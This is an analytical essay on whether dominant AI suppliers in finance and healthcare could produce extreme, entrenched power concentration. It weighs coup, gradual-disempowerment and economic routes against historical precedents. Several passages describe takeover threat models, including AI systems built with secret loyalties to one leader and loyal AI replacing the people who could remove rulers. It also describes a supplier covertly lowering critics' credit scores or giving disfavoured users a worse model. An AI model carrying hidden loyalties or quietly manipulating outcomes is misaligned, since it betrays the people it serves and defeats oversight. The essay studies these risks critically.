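In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs define power concentration as extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to severely disempower a majority of people, and if the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A scenario must therefore meet thresholds for severity, breadth and duration.

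The supplier that priced small loans out of the market would pass none of these tests. Losing a €2,000 loan is serious for an electrician, but she can still vote, work and go to court. Most people don't need such a loan, and a rival or a regulator might restore the market within a few years. A monopoly over American hospital records might last for decades and would control how hospitals share data, but it would not control whether patients can protest or change their government.

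The breadth threshold is especially high because Stead and Hobbs are concerned with the world's population. A dictator who used AI to take permanent control of the United States would rule only about 4 percent of the world's people. Most people would still call that extreme, so the definition is more useful for separating global catastrophes from other dangers than for deciding which dangers matter. The definition also requires the powerful to use their power, whereas for Pettit, unused power can dominate people.

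### How AI could concentrate power

*Extreme power concentration* (2025), written by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes one of the broadest arguments that AI could concentrate power. When companies replace workers with AI, she argues, income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of capital instead. Small groups can also take on projects that once required the cooperation of a large workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone repeating it with AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. A developer that automated AI research might also pull ahead of its competitors, because each generation of its models would help to build the next.

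Economic dominance could then turn into political control. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Hadshar also considers a company or country that outgrows everyone else. Suppose a company earns 1 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. After about 20 years it would earn as much as everyone else combined, and after about 40 it would earn 99 percent of world output. But the rest of the world would have those decades to tax the company, break it up or copy its technology.

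Hadshar calls these economic routes speculative, and the timing of the automation behind them is also uncertain. In a survey she cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all human occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a potentially much faster route. People who want to overthrow a government have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. With autonomous weapons and AI administrators, a leader would need far fewer people. Developers might build systems openly loyal to one leader, or build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. A small group might also keep the most powerful capabilities for itself.

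None of this requires a large share of a commercial market. A general could stage a coup with systems from a dozen competing suppliers if the systems all obeyed him. Market dominance matters more for secret loyalties, because a developer whose model runs in most banks, hospitals and ministries could hide one in more places. Hadshar points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that someone who seized one government would still be far from controlling the world.

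Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody staged a coup or otherwise planned to take power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither has ever been able to function without human work. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on wages, is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, every company and ministry would have its own reason to replace its workers, and those that refused would fall behind.

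Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The researchers also argue that the economy, culture and the state would stop correcting one another. For example, companies that grew rich from automation could lobby for laws that speed it up, and then grow even richer.

This can happen without a dominant supplier. A bank lends to the electrician because she earns enough to repay the loan, and American employers pay for health insurance partly because they need workers. If AI and robots did those jobs, even a thousand competing lenders and insurers could all have little reason to serve her. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power she lost could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively controls. That would be severe and permanent, but it is hard to call it concentration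 in the hands of a few people.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), comes closest to the argument about banks and hospitals. Carvalho describes an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which a few companies with human-level AI absorb much of the world economy. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt these companies from ordinary rules and help finance them. The companies then use their cheap capital to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that sell AI applications.

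AI companies also capture the profits of firms they don't buy. Once a firm has dismissed staff and reorganised its work around an AI model, it can't easily go back, so its supplier raises the price. The electrician's lenders were in the same position. Carvalho adds that AI companies could punish people they disliked by denying them access or secretly giving them a worse version.

The price rise would fail if a rival offered an equally good model for less, so Carvalho's scenario needs the leading companies to act together or the government to limit their number. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Carvalho thought this made it much more likely that model developers would have no lasting protection from competition, though companies selling AI applications might then become dominant instead.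 His worry about democracy would remain however many suppliers there were, because elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised the same concern in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), he warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" that would give a few people outsize political influence. By comparison, Hadshar put the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes Amodei describing AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

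*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei favours taxation as a remedy. He and his co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Donations spread money, but a tax would at least let a legislature decide who gets it, whereas donors make that choice themselves and can keep control of the company.

### Reach across sectors

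A supplier that dominated finance or healthcare would need to become important in other sectors before it could gain power over a whole society. The companies with the widest reach are near the start of the AI supply chain. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a bank, a hospital and a tax office may all depend on the same cloud provider.

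The companies with the most direct control over people's lives have a much narrower reach. UnitedHealth can refuse to pay for a patient's nursing care, and Epic can influence which software her hospital uses, but neither decides whether she gets a mortgage. Nvidia supplies almost everyone, but it doesn't decide who gets a mortgage either. A supplier would need both reach and control to threaten society as a whole, and no company in the evidence from finance and healthcare has both.

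Cloud firms could come closer to holding power across sectors. In Capgemini's survey, about half of banks and insurers wanted a large cloud firm to govern their AI agents. If hospitals and public agencies wanted the same, one firm might host the models, hold the access rules and keep the records of what the agents did in several sectors at once. But it would have little control over customers that could move all of this to another cloud within a few weeks, even if every sector kept using the same three firms.

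### The size of the largest AI developers

Hadshar observes that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 percent is about $1.2 trillion.

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). If that figure is right, it equals about 0.06 percent of world output and would have to grow 17-fold to reach 1 percent. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Together, the two companies' revenues equal a little over 0.1 percent of world output. By comparison, UnitedHealth alone had revenue of about $400 billion in 2024.

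Even these percentages overstate AI developers' share of the economy, because GDP counts only the value that each company adds, while revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers. When OpenAI pays a cloud firm that buys chips from Nvidia, the same dollar can appear in the revenue of all three.

But OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Suppose revenue continued to multiply by 3.3 every year from $70 billion, while world output grew by 5 percent a year in dollars.

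| Assumption about OpenAI's growth | Reaches 1% of world output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue multiplies by 3.3 every year | Early 2029 | Exceeds all of world output in early 2033 |
| Growth is 233% in the first year, then halves each year | Never | Peaks at about 0.8% of world output around 2032 |

Both rows start from the same revenue and the same first year of growth. The top row ends at an impossible figure, so growth has to slow at some point, but two or three years of data can't show when. A company also grows fastest while its market is new. Later, more of its sales have to come from customers who need the product less or already use a competitor's.

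A company also can't freely spend its revenue on gaining power. Kahn noted in January that the companies developing AI models were hugely unprofitable. They can spend investors' money on politics, but only while investors expect a return. Competition that pushed prices down to costs would keep these companies from becoming rich enough to have the influence Amodei fears. If competition didn't, a tax on very high profits could.

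### Political influence, credit and payments

Companies much smaller than 1 percent of the world economy can influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping laws and public attitudes. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into political groups that oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The AI industry can afford to fund election campaigns, but its members disagree about regulation. Its wealth would give it more political influence if they agreed, and less if political spending were limited.

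Companies in finance and healthcare could have power beyond their wealth, because they can put pressure on particular people. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, without a court order requiring them to. WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue. Controlling the usual ways to send money was enough for the companies to do this, without AI or a political campaign.

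An AI supplier could use credit scoring to punish its critics less visibly. It could, for example, secretly lower the scores of 1,000 journalists and politicians who had criticised it. In a country where 10 million people apply for loans, the national refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points even if all 1,000 were refused as a result. A bank would not notice this by checking its model's average accuracy. Someone could find the pattern by comparing critics with similar applicants, but would first have to suspect it. There is no documented case of an AI supplier doing this, and it would be difficult for a supplier that never learned applicants' names.

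Refusing someone care could hurt them more than refusing them a loan, and a patient in the middle of treatment can't wait for an appeal. But doctors, nurses and relatives would see the effects, so refusing care would be harder to hide. Medical and financial records may be more useful to someone seeking power than the ability to refuse care or loans. Bank records can show who paid a lawyer, a union or a clinic, and medical records can contain facts that a politician would pay to keep private. The attack on Change Healthcare showed how many such records one company can hold, although the criminals had no market power and got the records by breaking in.

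Banks, payment networks and insurers mostly hold these powers, not the companies that sell them AI. To use these powers, a supplier would have to act through its customers' software without being caught. Governments already have legal ways to freeze accounts and demand records, so a government that wanted to silence its critics could use a concentrated financial system more easily than a supplier could. Independent payment networks, rules that prevent suppliers from seeing people's identities, and courts that review account freezes would all make such pressure harder to apply.

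### Weakened checks and lasting control

British financial regulators can't easily ban the suppliers that banks depend on most, which already weakens a check on those suppliers' power. This can happen without anyone bribing or deceiving a regulator. If hospitals, tax offices and the police depended on the same supplier, ministers would face the same problem in all of these services at once.

Hadshar worries about a different kind of weakening, in which people lose the ability to notice what is happening. If officials ask an AI system whether to approve a merger, its advice may favour the company that built it, even if nobody intended that. Officials can also ask a competitor's model, but that helps only if it doesn't share the bias, and different models often make the same errors.

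The regulators' problem can be partly reversed. Regulators could ban a supplier if banks had tested a replacement, and a ministry that still employed people who understood the subject could reject an AI system's advice. These safeguards cost money every year and appear to achieve nothing until someone needs them, so a ministry under pressure to save money may well cut them.

A company that overcame every check would still have to keep its power for that power to count as extreme. Stead and Hobbs suggest several ways AI could make power last. Rulers and chief executives have always needed generals, officials or directors who could remove them, and loyal AI systems could replace these people. Workers whose jobs have been automated can't strike. AI systems could also preserve a leader's values after the leader dies, and a society might lose the skills to live without AI.

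Today's AI suppliers have nothing like this security. Rivals keep overtaking one another, and boards, investors and employees can still constrain a chief executive. The claim that such power would last has the least evidence of any part of the argument, because it depends on a level of automation that no country has reached. Income and payroll taxes on individuals still provide more than four fifths of American federal revenue, so the government depends on people who work. Elections, succession rules and human control of the armed forces would also make lasting control harder.

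Suppose a supplier dominates one sector and each further step (reach, economic weight, political influence, weakened checks and durability) has a 50 percent chance, given the steps before it. The chance of all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. At 80 percent for each step, it is 33 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but it is consistent to think every step fairly likely and the outcome unlikely. The calculation covers only this route. An AI-enabled coup could skip most of the steps, and gradual disempowerment wouldn't need a dominant company.

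### What 272 experts expected

The most detailed survey of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

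For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Power centralization" received an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. If governments and organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm at 18 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent). With practical and cost-effective safeguards, the figure was 11 percent. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, 23.5 percent included power centralization, a higher share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

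The 18 percent covers more than extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, because Saeri and colleagues' category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality. A financial loss above $100 billion, less than 0.1 percent of annual world output, could count as catastrophic. If AI companies overcharged the world's businesses by $25 billion a year, losses would pass that mark within five years while every government stayed in place. Some experts may have been thinking of an outcome like that, and others of a global dictatorship, which the scale also included.

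The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 20 percent completed the survey, and those most concerned about AI risk had the most reason to take part. The experts rated only risks within their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They also list power centralization among the risks with the most disagreement. The confidence interval measures uncertainty in the panel's average but doesn't measure how far that average may be from the truth.

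The survey is decent evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it gives only limited support to the argument that such power would begin in finance or healthcare. The experts ranked finance among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but the paper attributes this mainly to fraud, security weaknesses and system failures, not to dominant suppliers. For healthcare, it emphasises privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

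### Rival companies and the power of the state

All the extreme scenarios depend on AI becoming much more capable and taking over a large share of human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Hadshar accepts that AI may be less powerful than she fears, or that automated research may speed up progress only a little, in which case no developer could build a lasting lead. The sectoral argument depends less on further progress, because a bank can be stuck with its supplier even if AI never improves again.

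Competition between developers is a good objection to any scenario in which one company wins. If five developers sell similar models, none of them can force concessions from the whole economy by threatening to withdraw its model, and each has a reason to expose the others. Carvalho replies that a government may deliberately limit competition because it wants a national champion or fears that dangerous models will spread.

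Competition protects much less against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think competition drives it, since a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI. Rivalry between states has a similar effect, because a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fear falling behind one that has automated those jobs. Concerns about a single sector and about society as a whole can therefore justify opposite policies. A second and third AI supplier would protect a bank from high prices, but they might also make AI labour cheaper and so speed up the replacement of workers. The Delphi panel rated competitive races between developers about as severe a risk as power centralization.

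States can also overpower companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, whose Alipay service had more than a billion users, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised more than $30 billion. Regulators then made Ant restructure, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control of the company. Ant could not resist the regulators despite its size in payments, credit and data, a combination that should have made it hard to challenge. An AI provider also yielded to the US export-control directive of June 2026.

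These cases are strong evidence that a company could not easily come to rule a country. They are less reassuring about concentrated power in general, because the power Ant lost did not go to its customers. Carvalho expects governments and leading AI companies to merge their interests instead of fighting, as security agencies come to rely on the companies' models and the companies come to rely on public money and protection. Stead and Hobbs consider Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a warning of how such risks could appear.

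Hadshar concludes that closer government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. This risk also applies to the powers that protect banks. The British regulators' power to keep a departing supplier in service would help the electrician's lenders, but such powers would be far more dangerous in a country where the same officials could also order the supplier to cut off an opposition party's bank and no court would stop them.

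## Precedents and the case that the risk is overstated

Democracies have relied on private companies for railways, electricity, telephones and card payments for generations, and have mostly kept those companies under control. People who think the risk from AI suppliers is overstated argue from this record that governments already know how to restrain a private company that everyone needs. They add that banks and hospitals adopt AI too slowly, and supervise it too closely, to lose control of their decisions. They also think calling a supplier's market power a new AI risk draws attention away from existing remedies.

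The regulation of American railways is a good example of such a remedy. In 1887 Congress required railways to charge reasonable rates and banned them from unfairly favouring particular customers. Electricity and telephone companies later came under similar rules. If the electrician's lenders had bought their credit model from a company with the same duties, that company could not have raised its price from €5 to €70 a loan, and preventing the increase would not have required a theory of AI. But the railway regulator gained a clear power to set maximum rates only in 1906, so railway customers waited 19 years for a remedy that now seems obvious.

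### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity and the internet, not trivial. They separate what a model can do from what organisations do with it. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to decide to use them, and industries have to change their habits and rules. A better model speeds up only part of this. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

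AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, including predictions of insurance risk. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail outside tests. Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases at the University of Michigan, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, so this information made the model look more accurate in tests on old records but could not help it warn a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

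In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into adoption figures. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes as AI. Only about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. These figures are two years old, but the low autonomy of AI agents in the 2026 British survey fits the same pattern.

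Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks and keep working, because harm occurs when people use AI, not when researchers invent it. They prefer resilience to *nonproliferation*, which would limit how many organisations have access to powerful models. In a bank, resilience could mean a tested fallback, automatic limits that halt a malfunctioning system, and staff who know how to take over.

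We can cite their essay against the view that AI is about to take over lending and medicine, but not against the view that a dominant supplier would be dangerous. They list concentrated power among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, because people and companies will use AI to pursue their own interests. They also say that if a company were so large that its carelessness could do catastrophic damage before it went out of business, that concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident itself. They object to nonproliferation partly because it would leave fewer developers, so more applications would share one model's weaknesses, much as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s.

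Critics have mostly attacked the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, beginning with slow adoption. The project's side of the debate expects AI to transform the world within a decade. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they still expected very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

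*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. This objection matters more for banks and hospitals. Gradual effects also wouldn't show that a bank could easily get rid of AI.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and AAA is the highest grade. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued about 98 percent of all ratings and collected 90 percent of the revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the same Senate subcommittee that later investigated Medicare Advantage. The law required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so a company selling bonds to them needed a rating whether or not investors trusted the rating. A statute also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission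 (SEC) from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models, according to the report.

In the years before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages together and sold slices, or *tranches*, of the income. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so they lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Suppose the top tranche loses money if more than 20 of 100 mortgages default, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the tranche loses money about once in 1,200 cases. Now suppose that in one case out of ten, house prices fall across the country and each mortgage's chance of defaulting rises to 30 percent, while in the other nine it is just under 8 percent. The average chance is still 10 percent, but the top tranche loses money in about one case in ten.

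The three credit rating agencies' models gave too little weight to the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. Because the models made similar assumptions, a second rating gave investors little protection. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007 (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*). It downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*). The Senate subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis" (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*).

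Some of this was misconduct. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* (2015), S&P admitted that it decided whether to update a rating model based partly on how the update would affect its business with the banks that sold the securities. It also admitted that it kept issuing positive ratings in 2007 although relevant staff knew that many of the loans were delinquent and losses were probable. The banks paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency, so competition did not necessarily make ratings more honest. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that corporate bond ratings had become more generous and less informative as Fitch gained market share. A bank choosing a credit model has a better incentive, because it loses money if the model approves bad borrowers. The ratings case is closer to that of an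 insurer whose supplier earns more when it finds more reasons to refuse care.

The agencies were hard to sue because courts often treated ratings as opinions, which the American constitution protects as free speech. A regulation also shielded them from the liability that other experts accept when a company quotes them in a prospectus. The Justice Department still sued S&P for $5 billion, according to DS News. S&P settled with the department and the states for $1.375 billion, half of it a federal penalty. It paid another $125 million to California's public pension fund, according to Davis Polk's *McGraw Hill and Standard & Poor’s landmark settlements with DOJ*. Moody's settled with the federal government and a group of states for almost $864 million in 2017.

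The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee put the three agencies' revenue at over $6 billion a year by 2007, double the 2002 figure. The two government settlements totaled about $2.2 billion, at most 37 percent of the agencies' combined 2007 revenue.

Congress's attempt to correct the problem is even more relevant to AI suppliers. In July 2010 it removed the agencies' special protection from liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote them. Sellers of many asset-backed securities had to disclose the ratings, so they could not legally go ahead without the agencies' consent. Within days the SEC's staff told sellers that they could leave the ratings out, and it later extended this permission indefinitely. The new liability therefore had little effect where Congress had meant it to apply. The agencies did not have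 to bribe or threaten any official to get this result, because the market needed their ratings.

The precedent supports the sceptics' claim that the risk is old, since the rating agencies matched most of the argument's five premises without any AI. But it is also strong evidence that the risk is serious. It even meets the correction test, because dependence on the agencies weakened an attempt to hold them to account. Governments did fine the agencies, give regulators more powers and remove many references to ratings from the rules, yet the same three companies still issue more than 90% of ratings.

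### BlackRock's Aladdin

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built Aladdin to analyse the risks in its own investments and then sold it to others. Aladdin records what an investor owns, estimates how much the investor could lose if, say, interest rates rose, and helps staff process trades. Advisor Perspectives' *Larry Fink Turned Some Bad Trades Into a Billion-Dollar Business* (2023) traces Aladdin's growth from 10 clients with more than $400 billion of assets in 1998 to 135 clients with $7 trillion in 2008 and 1,000 in 2023.

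Those client numbers may not be comparable, because Finadium's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, counted only 240 clients. A third of them had $21.6 trillion on the platform. They included BlackRock's competitors Vanguard and State Street, half of the ten largest insurers, and Japan's government pension fund. BlackRock managed only 8 percent of the market in 2022, according to Institutional Investor's *BlackRock’s Ambition*, so its market share is a poor measure of how many institutions depend on its software.

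Critics have worried about Aladdin for over a decade. In DPN's *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth*, an unnamed executive at a financial technology company said that a serious bug could disrupt markets. Others feared that investors who used the same system would make the same mistakes. BlackRock (2014) published a paper on this fear of "group-think", and its executives have answered that each client applies its own views to the results. In Financial Advisor's *BlackRock Woos Wealth Managers With Risk X-Ray Tool*, one of them compared Aladdin to a car's dashboard, which informs the driver but doesn't steer.

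Nothing comparable to the failure of the rating agencies is known to have happened. This is better evidence that finance can depend on one supplier for a long time without disaster than that disaster is unlikely. If a serious failure had a 15 percent chance of occurring each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 18 years without one, the period since 2008 (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). BlackRock's engineers know far more than this count can show, and the true chance is probably much lower, but the clean record alone can't establish that. The British Treasury evidently thinks a failure could be serious, since it designated BlackRock a critical third party in November 2026.

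Aladdin's clients are also unusually able to protect themselves, because they are mostly large investors with their own risk departments and can buy from competitors such as the Danish company SimCorp. A small hospital has neither the specialists nor the bargaining power to do the same. Aladdin is therefore a more reassuring precedent for a large bank that uses AI to inform its staff than for a small lender that automatically follows a supplier's score.

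### Four claimed differences between AI and its predecessors

Outages across sectors are not new. Those who see AI as a distinct risk often point out that one foundation model can serve a bank, a hospital and a tax office. Electricity and Windows also serve all three, and CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers in hospitals and banks on the same day. It would be more unusual for one model to misjudge the same person in several sectors. Credit reports are a partial precedent, since American landlords and employers also use them, but each bureau supplies much the same file every time. A language model can be given different documents about someone at each institution and still misread them all in the same way. The 2025 research that found similar errors in models from different companies makes this plausible, but no known study has tracked the same people's results across lending and healthcare.

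AI's ability to replace judgement also has precedents, although Aladdin, which mostly calculates, isn't one of them. An AAA rating was a judgement, and regulation encouraged investors to rely on it. In the 1990s credit scores took over much of what American loan officers used to decide. Unlike these precedents, a single AI model can do many different tasks, such as reading a scan report, assessing a claim and writing the refusal letter.

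Some recent evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, and the software was a specialised image tool, not a foundation model. If the effect is real, a hospital that lost its AI supplier would have to rely on staff whose skills had declined. Pilots who rely on autopilots have a similar problem, so the mechanism isn't new.

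A more genuine difference is that AI is harder to inspect. S&P's analysts could read the formulas in its rating models, and banks arranging mortgage deals could run its software to see what rating a deal would get. The developer of a large language model can read every parameter and still not know why the model gave a particular answer, which was already true before 2025. The 2026 British survey also found that firms understand bought systems much less well than their own, but vendors' secrecy would explain some of that gap even if the models were simple. Regulators can test a model's results without understanding its workings, so its opacity makes supervision harder but not impossible.

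Hidden changes in behaviour may also make it harder to leave a supplier. When OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model, many users complained that they had lost its "personality". Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, called such changes "a whole new switching cost". An insurer's staff might have a similar problem if they had spent years learning which of a model's summaries they could trust.

A supplier can also enter its customers' business. Aladdin's clients give data and fees to a rival, and some SimCorp customers said they avoided Aladdin because they didn't want to "fund a competitor". American Airlines is an even closer precedent. Travel agents booked flights through its Sabre system, which listed American's own flights ahead of better ones from other airlines. Regulators banned such bias in 1984. The government dropped the rules twenty years later, after the airlines had sold their systems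 and travellers could book in other ways online. Epic's AI charting tool and OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor are recent signs of the same conflict of interest. However, a model developer would need a banking licence to compete with a bank for deposits, so it is more likely to compete with the firms that sell banks their software.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that AI's advantages compound, unlike those of earlier technologies, and eliminate competition over time. But telephone networks also became more useful as they grew, which helped the largest company grow further. AI developers, meanwhile, keep overtaking one another, and open models have stayed close behind the leading ones. The claim could come true if AI began to do most AI research and the leading developer kept the benefit to itself, but it is currently a forecast rather than an observed difference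 from earlier technologies.

### Does the AI label misdirect attention?

A regulator has limited staff. If it spends a year writing rules on how a hospital's AI should explain itself, it may neglect fees unrelated to AI that stop the hospital from changing record systems. The hospital could benefit more from having a second records vendor to choose from than from a transparent model sold by the only vendor. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that recasting existing risks as AI risks and giving priority to AI-specific measures would be "highly counterproductive". They were writing about dangers such as pandemics, not market power, but extending their warning to suppliers is reasonable.

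Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), helps distinguish measures that might deserve this criticism from those that don't. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's unforeseen dangers could justify banning the sale of some products. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies for what others do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

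By those criteria, direct supervision of critical suppliers is fairly ordinary. It does act before a failure, but Parliament created it through normal legislation, and it holds each supplier responsible for its own service. A licensing scheme that allowed only a few companies to develop powerful models would be more extraordinary. It might also leave banks with fewer suppliers.

A known remedy helps only if someone applies it, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience because it requires funding, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. They list hospitals among the institutions that are still poorly defended against cyberattacks. A Jotwell review of their work adds that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI. Banks already depend on their suppliers, so rules about notice periods and exit plans don't require any prediction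 about superintelligence.

Concern about concentrated AI power also shows little sign of having crowded out other work. Schwab and colleagues found only five provisions about such concentration in the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions. The sceptics are right more often about which remedy to choose than about how much attention the issue gets.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone is not enough to establish that catastrophe would follow. It is fair to expect those who fear the worst to explain how a company's influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Sceptics who say that competition law will deal with a supplier's price rise should likewise be able to show that it would do so before the small lenders had given up.

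### The benefits of adoption and the cost of reversing it

Delaying the use of AI in healthcare can lead to deaths. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women with results published in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. AI also cut their reading workload by 44 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. At those rates, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers in that year's screening. It might have found some of them later anyway, and others might never have caused harm, but a year's delay would still be a serious loss for some women.

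AI could help insurers approve care faster and help lenders identify good borrowers whom an old scorecard rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government too cautious to adopt AI may leave basic services to less accountable private companies, so slow adoption can increase dependence on those companies.

But the trial's benefits came from specialised screening software, which a hospital can use without signing a contract that makes it hard to leave the supplier. The debate should be about which conditions to attach to adoption and what drawbacks they would have. Delaying screening by a month to secure the hospital's right to its own data might be worthwhile, but a three-year delay probably wouldn't be.

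The slow pace of adoption so far gives the hospital time to negotiate those conditions, but it doesn't show that the hospital could leave easily later. Institutions that take years to adopt a technology usually take years to give it up, because they have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators both times. The factories that took 40 years to benefit from electricity could not have gone back to steam quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of inertia is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite its obvious drawbacks.

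A gradual change is also easy to overlook. When Aladdin had ten outside clients, any of them could probably have left without much trouble, and no regulator had a reason to ask how they would. A hospital that introduces AI screening this year can ask now how it would stop using the software. Its radiologists could, for instance, read a few hundred scans a month unaided, which would take up some of the time AI saves but keep them able to work without it.
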